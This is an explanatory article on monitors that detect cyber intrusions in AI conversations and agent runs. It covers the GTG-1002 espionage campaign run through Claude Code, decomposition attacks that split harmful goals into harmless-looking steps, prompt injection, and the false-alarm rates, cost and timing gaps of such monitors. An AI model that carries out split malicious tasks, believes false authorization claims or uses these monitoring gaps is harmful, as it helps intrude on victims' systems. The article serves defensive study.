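# Detecting cyber intrusions from whole AI conversations and agent trajectories

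## What these monitors read and why single requests are not enough

A misuse monitor is a system, separate from the AI model itself, that reads the model's traffic and flags or blocks harmful use. Companies that sell access to large language models run these monitors because some customers use the models for crime, including breaking into other people's computers. The simplest monitors check one message at a time. Others check a whole conversation, an agent's full run, or everything an account has done over days or weeks. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a browser and reading the results. Checking more than one message matters for cyber intrusions because an intrusion takes many steps, most of which can look like ordinary security or engineering work.

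### One intrusion, stage by stage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators did most of their work through its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and breached a handful of them.

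Its intrusion workflow began when a human operator entered a target. Claude looked for hosts and services on the target's network, tested them for weaknesses and wrote up the results. After an operator read the write-up and approved the break-in, Claude gained access. It then collected credentials and tried them on other internal systems, a stage called lateral movement. Next it searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and, once an operator had approved the selection, moved the data out. MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists much the same stages in its entry on the campaign. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

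The group's software split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Anthropic said each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing, and they mostly used standard open-source security tools. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic did not say how long detection took, and it could see only the part of the operation that ran through Claude.

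An honest security professional would have made many of the same requests. Penetration testers break into systems at the owner's request to find the weak points before attackers do. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes them as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Anthropic, describing the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, lists gaining access by unexpected means, escalating privileges, moving laterally and developing exploits as normal activities in a valid security assessment. It says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) likewise attributes the benefits for defenders and the dual-use risks to the same capabilities.

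The evidence lies mostly in the order of the requests, their target and the authorization behind them. A request to check whether a password works proves very little on its own. It is stronger evidence of an intrusion if the agent took that password from a company's server ten minutes earlier, and stronger still if a bulk export of the company's mail follows. Order alone is limited evidence because a penetration tester also goes from scanning to access to credentials, but a tester would seldom need to sort a client's files by their value to a foreign government.

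Knowing an agent's targets helps a monitor distinguish a proper security test from an intrusion, because a proper test has limits fixed in advance. Testers work under rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the American standards institute, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints established before a security test starts. These rules normally specify which systems may be tested. A monitor that can see the addresses an agent touches can compare them with the engagement the user has described.

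Authorization is the hardest of these to judge from the traffic, because the traffic contains only claims about it, and GTG-1002's claims were false. Providers can therefore check part of it outside the prompt. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has several access tiers, one of which covers authorized penetration testing and red teaming. But being a real security professional does not make a particular job authorized. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into.

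Some data support the view that single techniques are poor evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber work into ATT&CK's categories and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all the accounts, the breadth of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27). The paper attributes GTG-1002's rank to the way it chained techniques together with little human help. However, Anthropic devised the score itself, and because every account in the sample had been banned, the analysis compares attackers only with one another and doesn't show how well the same signals would separate attackers from honest testers.

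### From a message to a group of accounts

Monitors differ in the unit they judge. Some judge a single message, which can be a user's request, a model's reply or a tool's output. This is enough when the message's text alone shows the harm. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic blocks some activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft, at the request level on its most capable models.

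An exchange is a request and its reply, so it also shows whether the model complied and how much help it gave. A conversation is the series of exchanges within one context, the text that a model can see at one time. A monitor that reads a conversation can track the order of requests and detect when they no longer fit the user's stated purpose.

A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. It makes intrusions much easier to detect because it shows the commands the agent issued, the machines it reached and what came back. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a simulated example of a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. At message 14, the agent drafts an email designed to trick people out of their passwords, and at message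 25 it commits to sending it. It harvests the passwords that arrive, logs in with them, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at messages 67 and 68. The draft alone could belong to a company's own staff-awareness exercise, but that explanation is hard to sustain once the agent is mailing out stolen data.

An account groups many of one customer's conversations and runs, so a monitor that reads the whole account can see repetition, volume and targets that recur from week to week. It can also use evidence that a single-context monitor loses when the work moves to a new context. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarization, which condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic uses this technique to watch for harmful cyber use, among other things, and also compares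 signs such as sudden spikes in activity with the usual pattern of use.

The main weakness of account evidence is that it can point to the wrong person. When someone steals an API key, the credential that ties a program's requests to a paying customer, the provider's records attribute the thief's activity to the key's owner. In the 2026 report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

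The widest unit is a group of accounts. At this level, a monitor or an investigator can look for shared infrastructure, tools or victims, and compare the provider's data with outside reports of attacks. Providers often discover which accounts belong together only while investigating. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

### View, cadence and score

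Choosing a unit does not yet define a monitor. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by three choices. The view is the part of the trajectory that it sees. The cadence is the set of points at which it judges. The scoring function turns what it sees into a number, the suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold θ, and the monitor raises its first flag at the earliest point where the score reaches it:

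t\* = min { t in C : σₜ ≥ θ }

where C is the cadence and σₜ the score at message t. If no score reaches θ, there is no flag. A lower threshold catches more harm and produces more false alarms.

Three common designs fit the scheme as follows.

| Monitor | View | Cadence | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message filter | The current message | Every message | Harm in that message |
| Sequential monitor | Everything so far | Every message | The intent of the tasks taken together |
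| End-of-run reviewer | The complete record | Once, after the run | Whether the run was an attack |

In the password example, the filter checks the draft email without any information about what the agent will do with it. The sequential monitor rereads the conversation at each new message, so when the agent logs in with other people's passwords, the monitor can also use the earlier steps, in which the agent drafted the email, sent it and collected the passwords. The end-of-run reviewer has the most evidence, but only after the data has been taken.

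Monitors vary in how they produce a score and in what they see. The score can come from a language model that writes a few sentences of reasoning and ends with a number from 1 to 10, or from a classifier's estimated probability that the content is unsafe. Pramod and colleagues cite research by Arike and others in which monitors often did better when they saw less, so they test a two-step design in which one model quotes the suspicious passages and a second scores only the quotes. The detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), an end-of-run reviewer, reads the names, arguments and responses of an agent's tool calls but has no access to the agent's internal reasoning.

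The scoring instruction also determines whether a monitor judges the content of the requests, meaning what the tasks add up to, or the agent's action, meaning whether its current step does harm. These judgments can differ when the agent refuses, and also under prompt injection, where a harmful instruction reaches the agent inside a tool result, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a sequential monitor that judged content did about as well as chance on injection, while one that judged actions did very well. The test design explains much of the gap, because the harmless runs contained the same injected instruction, which the agent had declined to follow. The wording therefore did little to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

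Judging actions alone is harder to justify when the account holder directs the intrusion. If someone asks for help with stolen credentials and the agent refuses, that run does no damage, and a monitor that guards the agent's actions can reasonably ignore it. But a provider deciding whether to keep the customer would still want to know about the request.

Monitors also differ in whether they block during a run or review it afterwards. A monitor that blocks must decide on partial evidence, and its errors interrupt people's work. A reviewer can wait for the whole record, but cannot recall data that has already left a network. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it executes the harmful goal. In the password example, a flag at message 25 would count, but one at message 1 would be too early to justify stopping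 anyone and one at message 71 would be too late to help. An end-of-run reviewer always misses this window. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* accordingly recommends its detector for compliance audits, incident investigation and forensic work, not real-time blocking.

Deployed systems combine monitoring during a conversation with later investigation across an account. In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic describes classifiers that run during a conversation and can add instructions to steer the model's response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from responding. Anthropic also investigates patterns across an account, which can later lead to a warning or a ban.

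### Measuring a monitor

Four measures recur in the evidence on these monitors. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent. Precision depends on both the monitor and how common misuse is, and it falls steeply when misuse is rare.

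All of these figures are measured at a single threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the scores across every threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful conversations score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 2. The harmful conversation scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, since only the 4 loses to the 5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A monitor with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator can use in practice, and the AUC doesn't measure whether the flag came in time.

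A sequential monitor that judges a harmless run at 70 points has 70 chances to raise a false alarm, so its false-positive rate per message can be far lower than its rate per run. Pramod and colleagues count a harmless run as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point, and they report recall at thresholds that keep the per-run rate at or below 10 percent.

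## What calculation shows about false alarms, cost and delay

A monitor with a 10 percent false-positive rate would raise far more false alerts than correct ones on a provider's live traffic, where attacks are presumably rare, even though the same rate can look tolerable in a benchmark where half the runs are harmful. This can be calculated before testing any model. Similar arithmetic gives lower limits on the cost of reading a long run and on how soon a monitor can raise a flag.

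### Rare attacks make most alerts false

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how rare its target is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the people who have the disease.

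Axelsson assumed a small site that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be true. Lowering the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000 would raise that share to 66 percent, or to 58 percent if the detector caught only 70 percent of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms. He acknowledged that his inputs were subjective and that treating ten records as one event was a simplification.

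The same calculation works for AI traffic. If π is the share of runs that are malicious, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 agent runs, 100 of them malicious, and a monitor gives one verdict per run and catches 95 percent of the malicious ones. The monitor then raises 95 correct alerts in every row below.

| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
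|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

If a reviewer needed five minutes per alert, the top row would take more than 8,300 hours of work and the 0.1 percent row about 91. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, catching all 100 malicious runs would only raise precision from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate must be about equal to recall times the share of malicious runs, which here is 0.0095 percent, or one harmless run in about 10,500. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could work with at most 50 percent false alarms. Even that seemed generous to him, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device by that point.

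Precision depends heavily on the assumption that 100 of the million runs are malicious. With 1,000 malicious runs, a monitor with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would have a precision of 49 percent, and with ten it would have 0.9 percent. A published precision figure therefore means little without its base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for rogue agents, reports a monitor with 95.4 percent recall and a 5.6 percent false-positive rate, and calculates that 60 percent of its alerts would be true when 8.1 percent of runs are rogue. If one run in 10,000 were malicious, the same rates would give a precision of 0.17 percent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calculates precision at a stated base rate chosen to match deployment.

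*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples in the evaluations it audited. One of the detectors it tested had an AUC of 0.879. At a 2 percent attack rate, that detector's precision was 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1 percent attack rate, its precision was 0.4 percent. The tests concerned prompt injection, so these numbers don't measure how well anyone can detect a customer who sets out to break into a network, but rarity lowers precision in the same way there.

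Precision also depends on what the harmless traffic looks like. The same detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7 percent of harmless runs that resembled attacks. At a 2 percent attack rate, its precision was 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all of them resembled attacks. In cyber monitoring, the harmless runs that resemble attacks are authorized security tests. Suppose that 1 percent of harmless runs are such tests, and that a monitor flags 5 percent of them but only 0.05 percent of other harmless runs. About half of its false alarms would fall on security professionals, even though its overall false-positive rate would be only about 0.1 percent.

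Rates this low are hard to measure. Abbasi and colleagues tested another detector that flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but they calculated that its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, assuming that the runs are independent and resemble real traffic. Pramod and colleagues tested the decomposition monitors in their misuse benchmark on only 525 harmless runs.

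Some monitors cannot reach a low false-positive rate at any threshold. If 5 percent of harmless runs receive the top score of 10, every threshold that flags anything also flags those runs. Pramod and colleagues tested three core monitor designs on two kinds of attack with one model, and in five of the six combinations no threshold kept the false-positive rate to 2 percent. Even 2 percent is 200 times the 0.01 percent rate at which about half the alerts in the illustration would be true.

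### How repeated judgments add up

All of these figures assume one verdict per run. A sequential monitor can raise a false alarm at any step. If it wrongly flags a harmless step with probability q, and its errors at different steps are independent, then over n steps

false-positive rate per run = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1 percent and 200 steps, the monitor flags about 18 percent of harmless runs. That is about 181,000 false alarms in the illustrative million runs. To lower the rate per run to 0.1 percent under the same assumptions, the monitor could make only one error in about 200,000 judgments.

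In real runs, a monitor's errors at different steps are correlated. A sequential monitor rereads almost the same text each time, so whatever misled it at step 40 is still there at step 41. The user's purpose also persists, so an authorized penetration test looks suspicious from start to finish. If the average error rate is 0.1 percent per step, the share of 200-step runs with at least one false flag can be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent. It is 0.1 percent if the monitor flags either every step of a run or none, and 20 percent if no run receives more than one false flag. When errors cluster in the same runs, the share falls below the 18 percent expected from independent errors.

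Suppose that 1 percent of harmless runs are security tests, and that the monitor flags each step of a security test with a probability of 10 percent and never flags any other harmless run. The average false-alarm rate per step is still 0.1 percent, but the rate per run is now 1 percent instead of 18 percent. All the false alarms fall on security tests, and over 200 steps nearly every security test gets at least one.

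Measured results show the problem is real but don't confirm any of these assumed rates. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that checks at each step whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user did not set, and flags the whole run if any step fails. In one version, it flagged 84.7 percent of the attacked runs in their main benchmark and 22.1 percent of the harmless ones. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues used the same any-step rule in one test of models that check physics solutions for errors, and noted that its false positives accumulate with length (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026).

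An operator can account for false alarms accumulating over a run by setting the threshold on whole runs. The operator collects harmless runs, takes each run's highest step score, and picks a threshold that only the permitted share of these scores reaches. This method does not assume that scores at different steps are independent, but the resulting false-alarm rate holds only for runs of similar length and content. A threshold set on 50-step coding jobs would produce more false alarms on 500-step ones.

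### What it costs to reread a run

Language model providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of monitoring one run as the tokens the monitor reads across all its checks times the input price, plus the tokens it writes times the output price. If a monitor rereads the whole record at every check, its input grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

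Take a run of 200 steps with 1,000 tokens each, and ignore the monitor's instructions. A single pass at the end reads 200,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything at every step reads 1,000 tokens at the first check, 2,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100,000

That is about 100 times as many tokens as the single pass reads. If the monitor rereads the record only at every tenth step, it makes 20 checks and reads 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 2,100,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the run would double the number of tokens read in the single pass and roughly quadruple the number read under either rereading schedule.

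Caching reduces this cost. As a model reads, it computes a set of numbers for each token, which it uses when it processes later tokens. A provider can keep these numbers, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model only has to process what is new. This works well for a run's record because new text is only added at the end. If reading cached text were free, checking every step would mean paying for only 200,000 tokens. The table assumes that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one and that the cache lasts from one check to the next.

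| Monitor in the illustration | Checks | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, once at the end | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Whole record, every tenth step | 20 | 2,100,000 | 390,000 |
| Whole record, every step | 200 | 20,100,000 | 2,190,000 |
| Last ten steps only, every step | 200 | 1,955,000 | 1,955,000 |

Under these assumptions, caching cuts the cost of checking every step by about 90%, but checking every step still costs 11 times as much as the single pass. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the monitor in the last row because the beginning of its text changes at each check. That monitor also reads only the last ten steps, so it could detect an agent using a password but miss that the agent had stolen it 50 steps earlier.

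Caching does not reduce the cost of the text that the monitor writes. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning at each check, 200 checks produce 40,000 output tokens, which providers usually price higher than input. Longer reasoning is not always worth the cost. When Pramod and colleagues asked two models to reason step by step before scoring, the models wrote 38 to 113 times as much, and the AUC on decomposition attacks rose slightly for one and fell slightly for the other.

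### Cascades save money and cap recall

In a cascade, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes only suspicious runs to a costlier one. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per run, the costly one c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share p of all runs, the average cost per run is

c₁ + p × c₂

If the cheap monitor costs 1 cent per run, the costly one costs $1, and the cheap one passes on 2 percent of runs, the average cost per run is 1 + 0.02 × 100, or 3 cents. A million runs would then cost the provider $30,000, compared with $1,000,000 if the costly monitor read them all. Because attacks are rare, nearly all of the runs passed on are harmless, so the cheap monitor's false-positive rate largely determines the cost. If the cheap monitor judged every step and passed on 18 percent of runs, as in the independent-step calculation, the average would rise to 19 cents.

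The costly monitor checks only the runs that the cheap one passes on. The cascade's recall is therefore the cheap monitor's recall multiplied by the costly monitor's recall on the malicious runs it receives, and it cannot exceed the cheap monitor's recall. Suppose the cheap monitor passes on 95 of the 100 malicious runs in the illustration, and the costly one flags 90 percent of those. The cascade then catches about 86, and with a perfect second stage it would catch 95.

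The second stage can remove false alarms. If it clears 95 percent of the roughly 20,000 harmless runs that reach it, about 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is about 8 percent. The 95 percent rate must be measured on runs that the first stage flags. A rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too high, because harmless runs that the first stage flags are likely to be harder than average for the second stage too.

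An operator who wants higher recall can lower the first threshold and pay for more second readings. Sending 10 percent of runs for a second reading instead of 2 percent would raise the average cost from 3 cents to 11 cents. But lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch decomposition attacks if the cheap monitor reads one message at a time, because the operator would have to send a large part of all traffic for a second reading to include the steps of those attacks.

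### Fewer checks leave more time for the intruder

In a 200-step run, checking every tenth step costs about a tenth as much as checking every step, and it reduces the number of possible false alarms from 200 to 20. If each check has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the false-positive rate per run would be about 2 percent instead of 18. But checking less often delays detection. If step 11 is the first harmful one, the agent completes nine more steps before the check after step 20 begins. If the agent keeps working during the check, taking a step every five seconds, and the check takes 30 seconds, it completes another six before the check finishes. With a single review at the end of the run, the agent could complete 189 more steps after step 11 before the review begins.

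Checks run at fixed time intervals can leave much larger gaps. An attacker can run several agents at once, as GTG-1002 did with its Claude sub-agents. If ten agents each act every five seconds and a monitor reviews the account once an hour, the agents can complete 7,200 actions between reviews.

How much delay matters depends on how quickly the harm unfolds. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the median harm window was ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection. Suppose a monitor checks every k messages and the window opens at a random point between checks. A window of w messages then contains a check with probability w/k, or with certainty if w is at least k. A monitor that checks every ten messages would always check within a ten-message window, but would check within a two-message window only 20 percent of the time. If it checked every 50 messages, the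 chance would fall to 20 percent for the ten-message window and 4 percent for the two-message window. Some decomposition windows may be shorter than the ten-message median, so even checking every ten messages could miss them. A check inside the window also helps only if the monitor recognizes the harm.

A monitor can avoid the gap by holding each action until it has given a verdict. If each verdict takes two seconds, checking 200 actions adds almost seven minutes to the run, and every honest customer waits too. An operator could hold only the actions with serious consequences, such as logging in to a new machine or sending data outside the network. This is another form of cascade, because any action the first filter doesn't flag as serious goes ahead unchecked.

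Operators can also wait before acting on a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on conventional intrusion detection, argues that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. A simple version for an AI monitor would be to act only on a second flag. With 200 independent checks and a 0.1 percent error rate, that would cut the share of harmless runs stopped from 18 percent to about 1.7 percent, but it would give an intruder the time between the two flags. The real reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because a monitor that misreads a penetration test once will probably misread it again at the next step.

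## Controlled tests on harmful tasks split into steps

To test a monitor on decomposition attacks, researchers rewrite a harmful goal as a series of ordinary-looking requests and count how often the monitor flags the series. These tests measure the detection rate, which was only assumed in the calculations about false alarms and cost. Most cover misuse in general, including fraud and harassment, and only a few involve breaking into computers.

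### Split tasks get past refusals and single-request filters

Models trained to refuse harmful requests do so much less often when a task is split into steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft and unauthorized access. The test environment had working databases, code repositories and file storage. Each agent received every task both as a single instruction and as a series of about six requests. Six of the agents refused 88 to 96 percent of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17 percent of the split ones. Those six fully completed at most 3 percent of the tasks when given them whole, and 43 to 68 percent when the tasks were split.

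Newer models refused only slightly more of the split tasks. Claude Opus 5 refused 15 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 17 percent, compared with 6 percent for the older and smaller GPT-5-mini. Splitting the tasks reduced refusals in all eight categories. The researchers cleared the conversation after each request to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts, so the agents had little chance to connect the requests.

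Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the 1,522 requests, one at a time, to three guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models labelled about 97 percent of the requests harmless. The researchers had designed the tasks to get past filters that check each request separately. They did not test a monitor that reads the whole series.

### Rereading the requests at every step

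*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an early study with 50 agent tasks, used existing language models to monitor whole series of steps. The best monitor distinguished harmful series from harmless ones with 86 percent accuracy. The monitors were much less accurate on split tasks than on the same goals stated outright. Making basic changes to the prompt, combining several monitors, or using a more capable model did not reliably help.

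A larger follow-up, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, question answering and image generation. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking requests, and these versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87 percent of the time on average.

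The agent part of the dataset contains 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. According to Pramod and colleagues, who later built their own benchmark on the dataset, Chen and colleagues adapted the harmful goals from AgentHarm, an earlier collection of harmful agent tasks. They split each goal into three to thirteen requests and had people check the result. The median series has seven requests. A label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, which is the last request in 479 of the 582 series.

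Chen and colleagues' sequential monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates at each step the probability that together they serve a harmful goal, and stops the conversation if that probability crosses a threshold. With a carefully written prompt, a small, cheap model reached a defense success rate of 93 percent, better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. They conclude that defending against these attacks is "surprisingly easy". Mixing unrelated tasks into the series had sharply lowered accuracy in the 50-task study, but they report that their final monitor stayed robust even when they combined such mixing with automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks that work.

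They also report that the monitor cut costs by 90 percent and latency, the time a user waits, by 50 percent. They don't name the baseline in the abstract, but it is most likely reasoning models such as o3-mini, since Pramod and colleagues summarize the result as a small model beating reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. In any case, the savings are relative to another monitor, so a provider that has none would still spend more by adding this one.

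The 93 percent figure is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a monitor can stop every attack by flagging everything. Pramod and colleagues measured false positives by running nine of the prompts from Chen and colleagues on the agent tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. Five of the prompts caught 93 to 95 percent of the harmful runs while flagging at most 10 percent of the harmless ones. The other four, which all included worked examples, had no threshold that met the 10 percent limit, because the monitor gave its highest score to between 10 and 31 percent of the harmless runs. A detection rate near 93 percent therefore holds up on other models, but with a false-positive rate that would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms wherever attacks are rare.

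The evidence for using small models is stronger. Pramod and colleagues tested Qwen models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and a sequential monitor using the smallest still had an AUC of 0.94 on split tasks.

Chen and colleagues gave full credit to any flag raised at or before the labelled request. Their score therefore penalizes late flags but not premature ones, such as a flag raised at the first request, when there were no earlier requests to connect it to.

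### The harm window and interval credit

Pramod and colleagues wanted to measure both errors, but DecomposedHarm contains only the users' requests, so they had Gemma 4 write everything else, including the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' output. This gave them 1,165 runs of split tasks, plus 582 harmful runs with unrelated requests mixed in. They added 1,644 runs in which the agent refuses partway and 2,828 prompt injection runs, for a total of about 6,200 trajectories. They then compared 17 monitor configurations on these trajectories, 14 using prompted language models and three using guard models.

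In the benchmark's phishing example, the harm window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email that tricks people out of their passwords, to message 68, when it mails out the stolen data. The draft at message 14 falls outside the window because a draft that nobody receives does no harm. In general,

interval credit = 1 if E ≤ t\* ≤ X, and 0 otherwise

where t\* is the monitor's first flag, E is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful, and X is the first tool call at or after the message in which it commits to the final goal. A monitor's interval credit on the benchmark is its average over the harmful runs. Only the first flag counts, because a deployed monitor would already have stopped the run. In the example, a monitor that flags message 14 and then message 25 earns nothing.

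The table gives split-task results for four of the designs, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and interval credit are the best values each design reached at any threshold that flagged at most 10 percent of the harmless runs.

| Monitor | What it judges | AUC | Recall | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent's current message, with no history | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| Sequential | The intent of all the tasks so far, at every message | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 |
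| Action-judging sequential | The agent's current action, in the light of the history | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | Suspicious quotes that a separate model call picked out | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 |

Reading the history helps, as the sequential monitor's AUC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the baseline's on all nine models that ran both. But the baseline's recall of 78 percent is surprisingly high for a monitor that sees one message at a time, since guard models let through 97 percent of the single requests in the test by Kothamasu and colleagues. One likely reason is that the baseline reads the agent's messages, in which the agent announces what it is about to do, while those guard models read only the user's requests. The two datasets also differ, and the split tasks in DecomposedHarm may reveal more of their harmful purpose.

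Both studies tested Llama Guard 4. It labelled as harmless 97 percent of the isolated requests from Kothamasu and colleagues. When Pramod and colleagues gave it the whole transcript up to each agent message, it caught 83 percent of the harmful runs at the 10 percent limit. The comparison is rough because the tasks and thresholds differed, but it suggests that even a guard model built for single exchanges can detect a split task if given enough of the run.

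Mixing in unrelated requests lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points on Gemma 4. This drop may understate the difficulty, because the mixed runs average 42 messages and the harmless runs used for comparison average 28, which gave the monitor more chances to flag a harmful run than a harmless one. *PsychoPass* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same problem. Its classifier for conversations that lead a model step by step towards harm had an AUC of 0.99, but only about 0.65–0.70 after controlling for conversation length. Length can't account for much of the result on the unmixed split tasks, where harmful runs average 30 messages and harmless ones 28.

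### Why so many flags came early

The sequential monitor had the highest recall in the table and the lowest interval credit. Nearly all of its uncredited flags came too early. In one check, Pramod and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance on a separate set of harmless runs. At that threshold, the monitor's first flag came before the harm window in 89 percent of the harmful runs, inside it in 4 percent and after it in 1 percent. It missed the remaining 6 percent. The interval credit of 0.166 in the table is higher than 4 percent because it comes from a stricter threshold, which delays the first flag. The delay moves some flags into the window, but the monitor also misses more runs at that threshold.

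The sequential monitor loses some interval credit because it scores every message, while the window always opens on a message from the agent. In the phishing example, message 24 is the user's request to send the email and message 25 is the agent's agreement. A flag at message 24 gets no credit, although it would let the provider stop the email one step sooner. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the sequential monitor's interval credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410, close to the action-judging version's 0.433. Flags on user messages therefore account for 0.244 of the 0.790 gap between recall and interval credit, or about 31 percent.

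Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 flags from three monitors that came even earlier, more than one message before the window. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting the phishing message, searching for a target's credentials or compiling a profile of a private person from public pages. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the label was a few messages late. Only one was a clear mistake, in which the monitor flagged an agent for reading its own user's mailbox.

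Flagging preparation is an error if the flag ends the session, since the user has done no harm yet and may have an innocent purpose, but an early flag is useful if it only sends the run to a reviewer. Interval credit treats every flag as stopping the run, so it understates how well these monitors would work at finding cases for review. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, recommends that monitors report the earliest point at which the harmful objective can be identified. In many of these runs, that point probably comes before the agent commits to anything, and measuring from there would distinguish flags based on evidence from lucky guesses.

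The ranking of the designs by interval credit is also less certain than the table suggests, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold knowing the correct answers. They repeated the analysis 500 times, each time setting the threshold on a tenth of the harmless runs and testing on the rest. Recall hardly changed. Average interval credit fell to 0.36 for extract-and-evaluate, 0.26 for the action-judging monitor and 0.035 for the sequential one, while the baseline, at 0.33, moved into second place. An operator who sets a threshold on past traffic has the same problem, and can realistically expect about a third of these designs' first flags, at best, to land inside the window.

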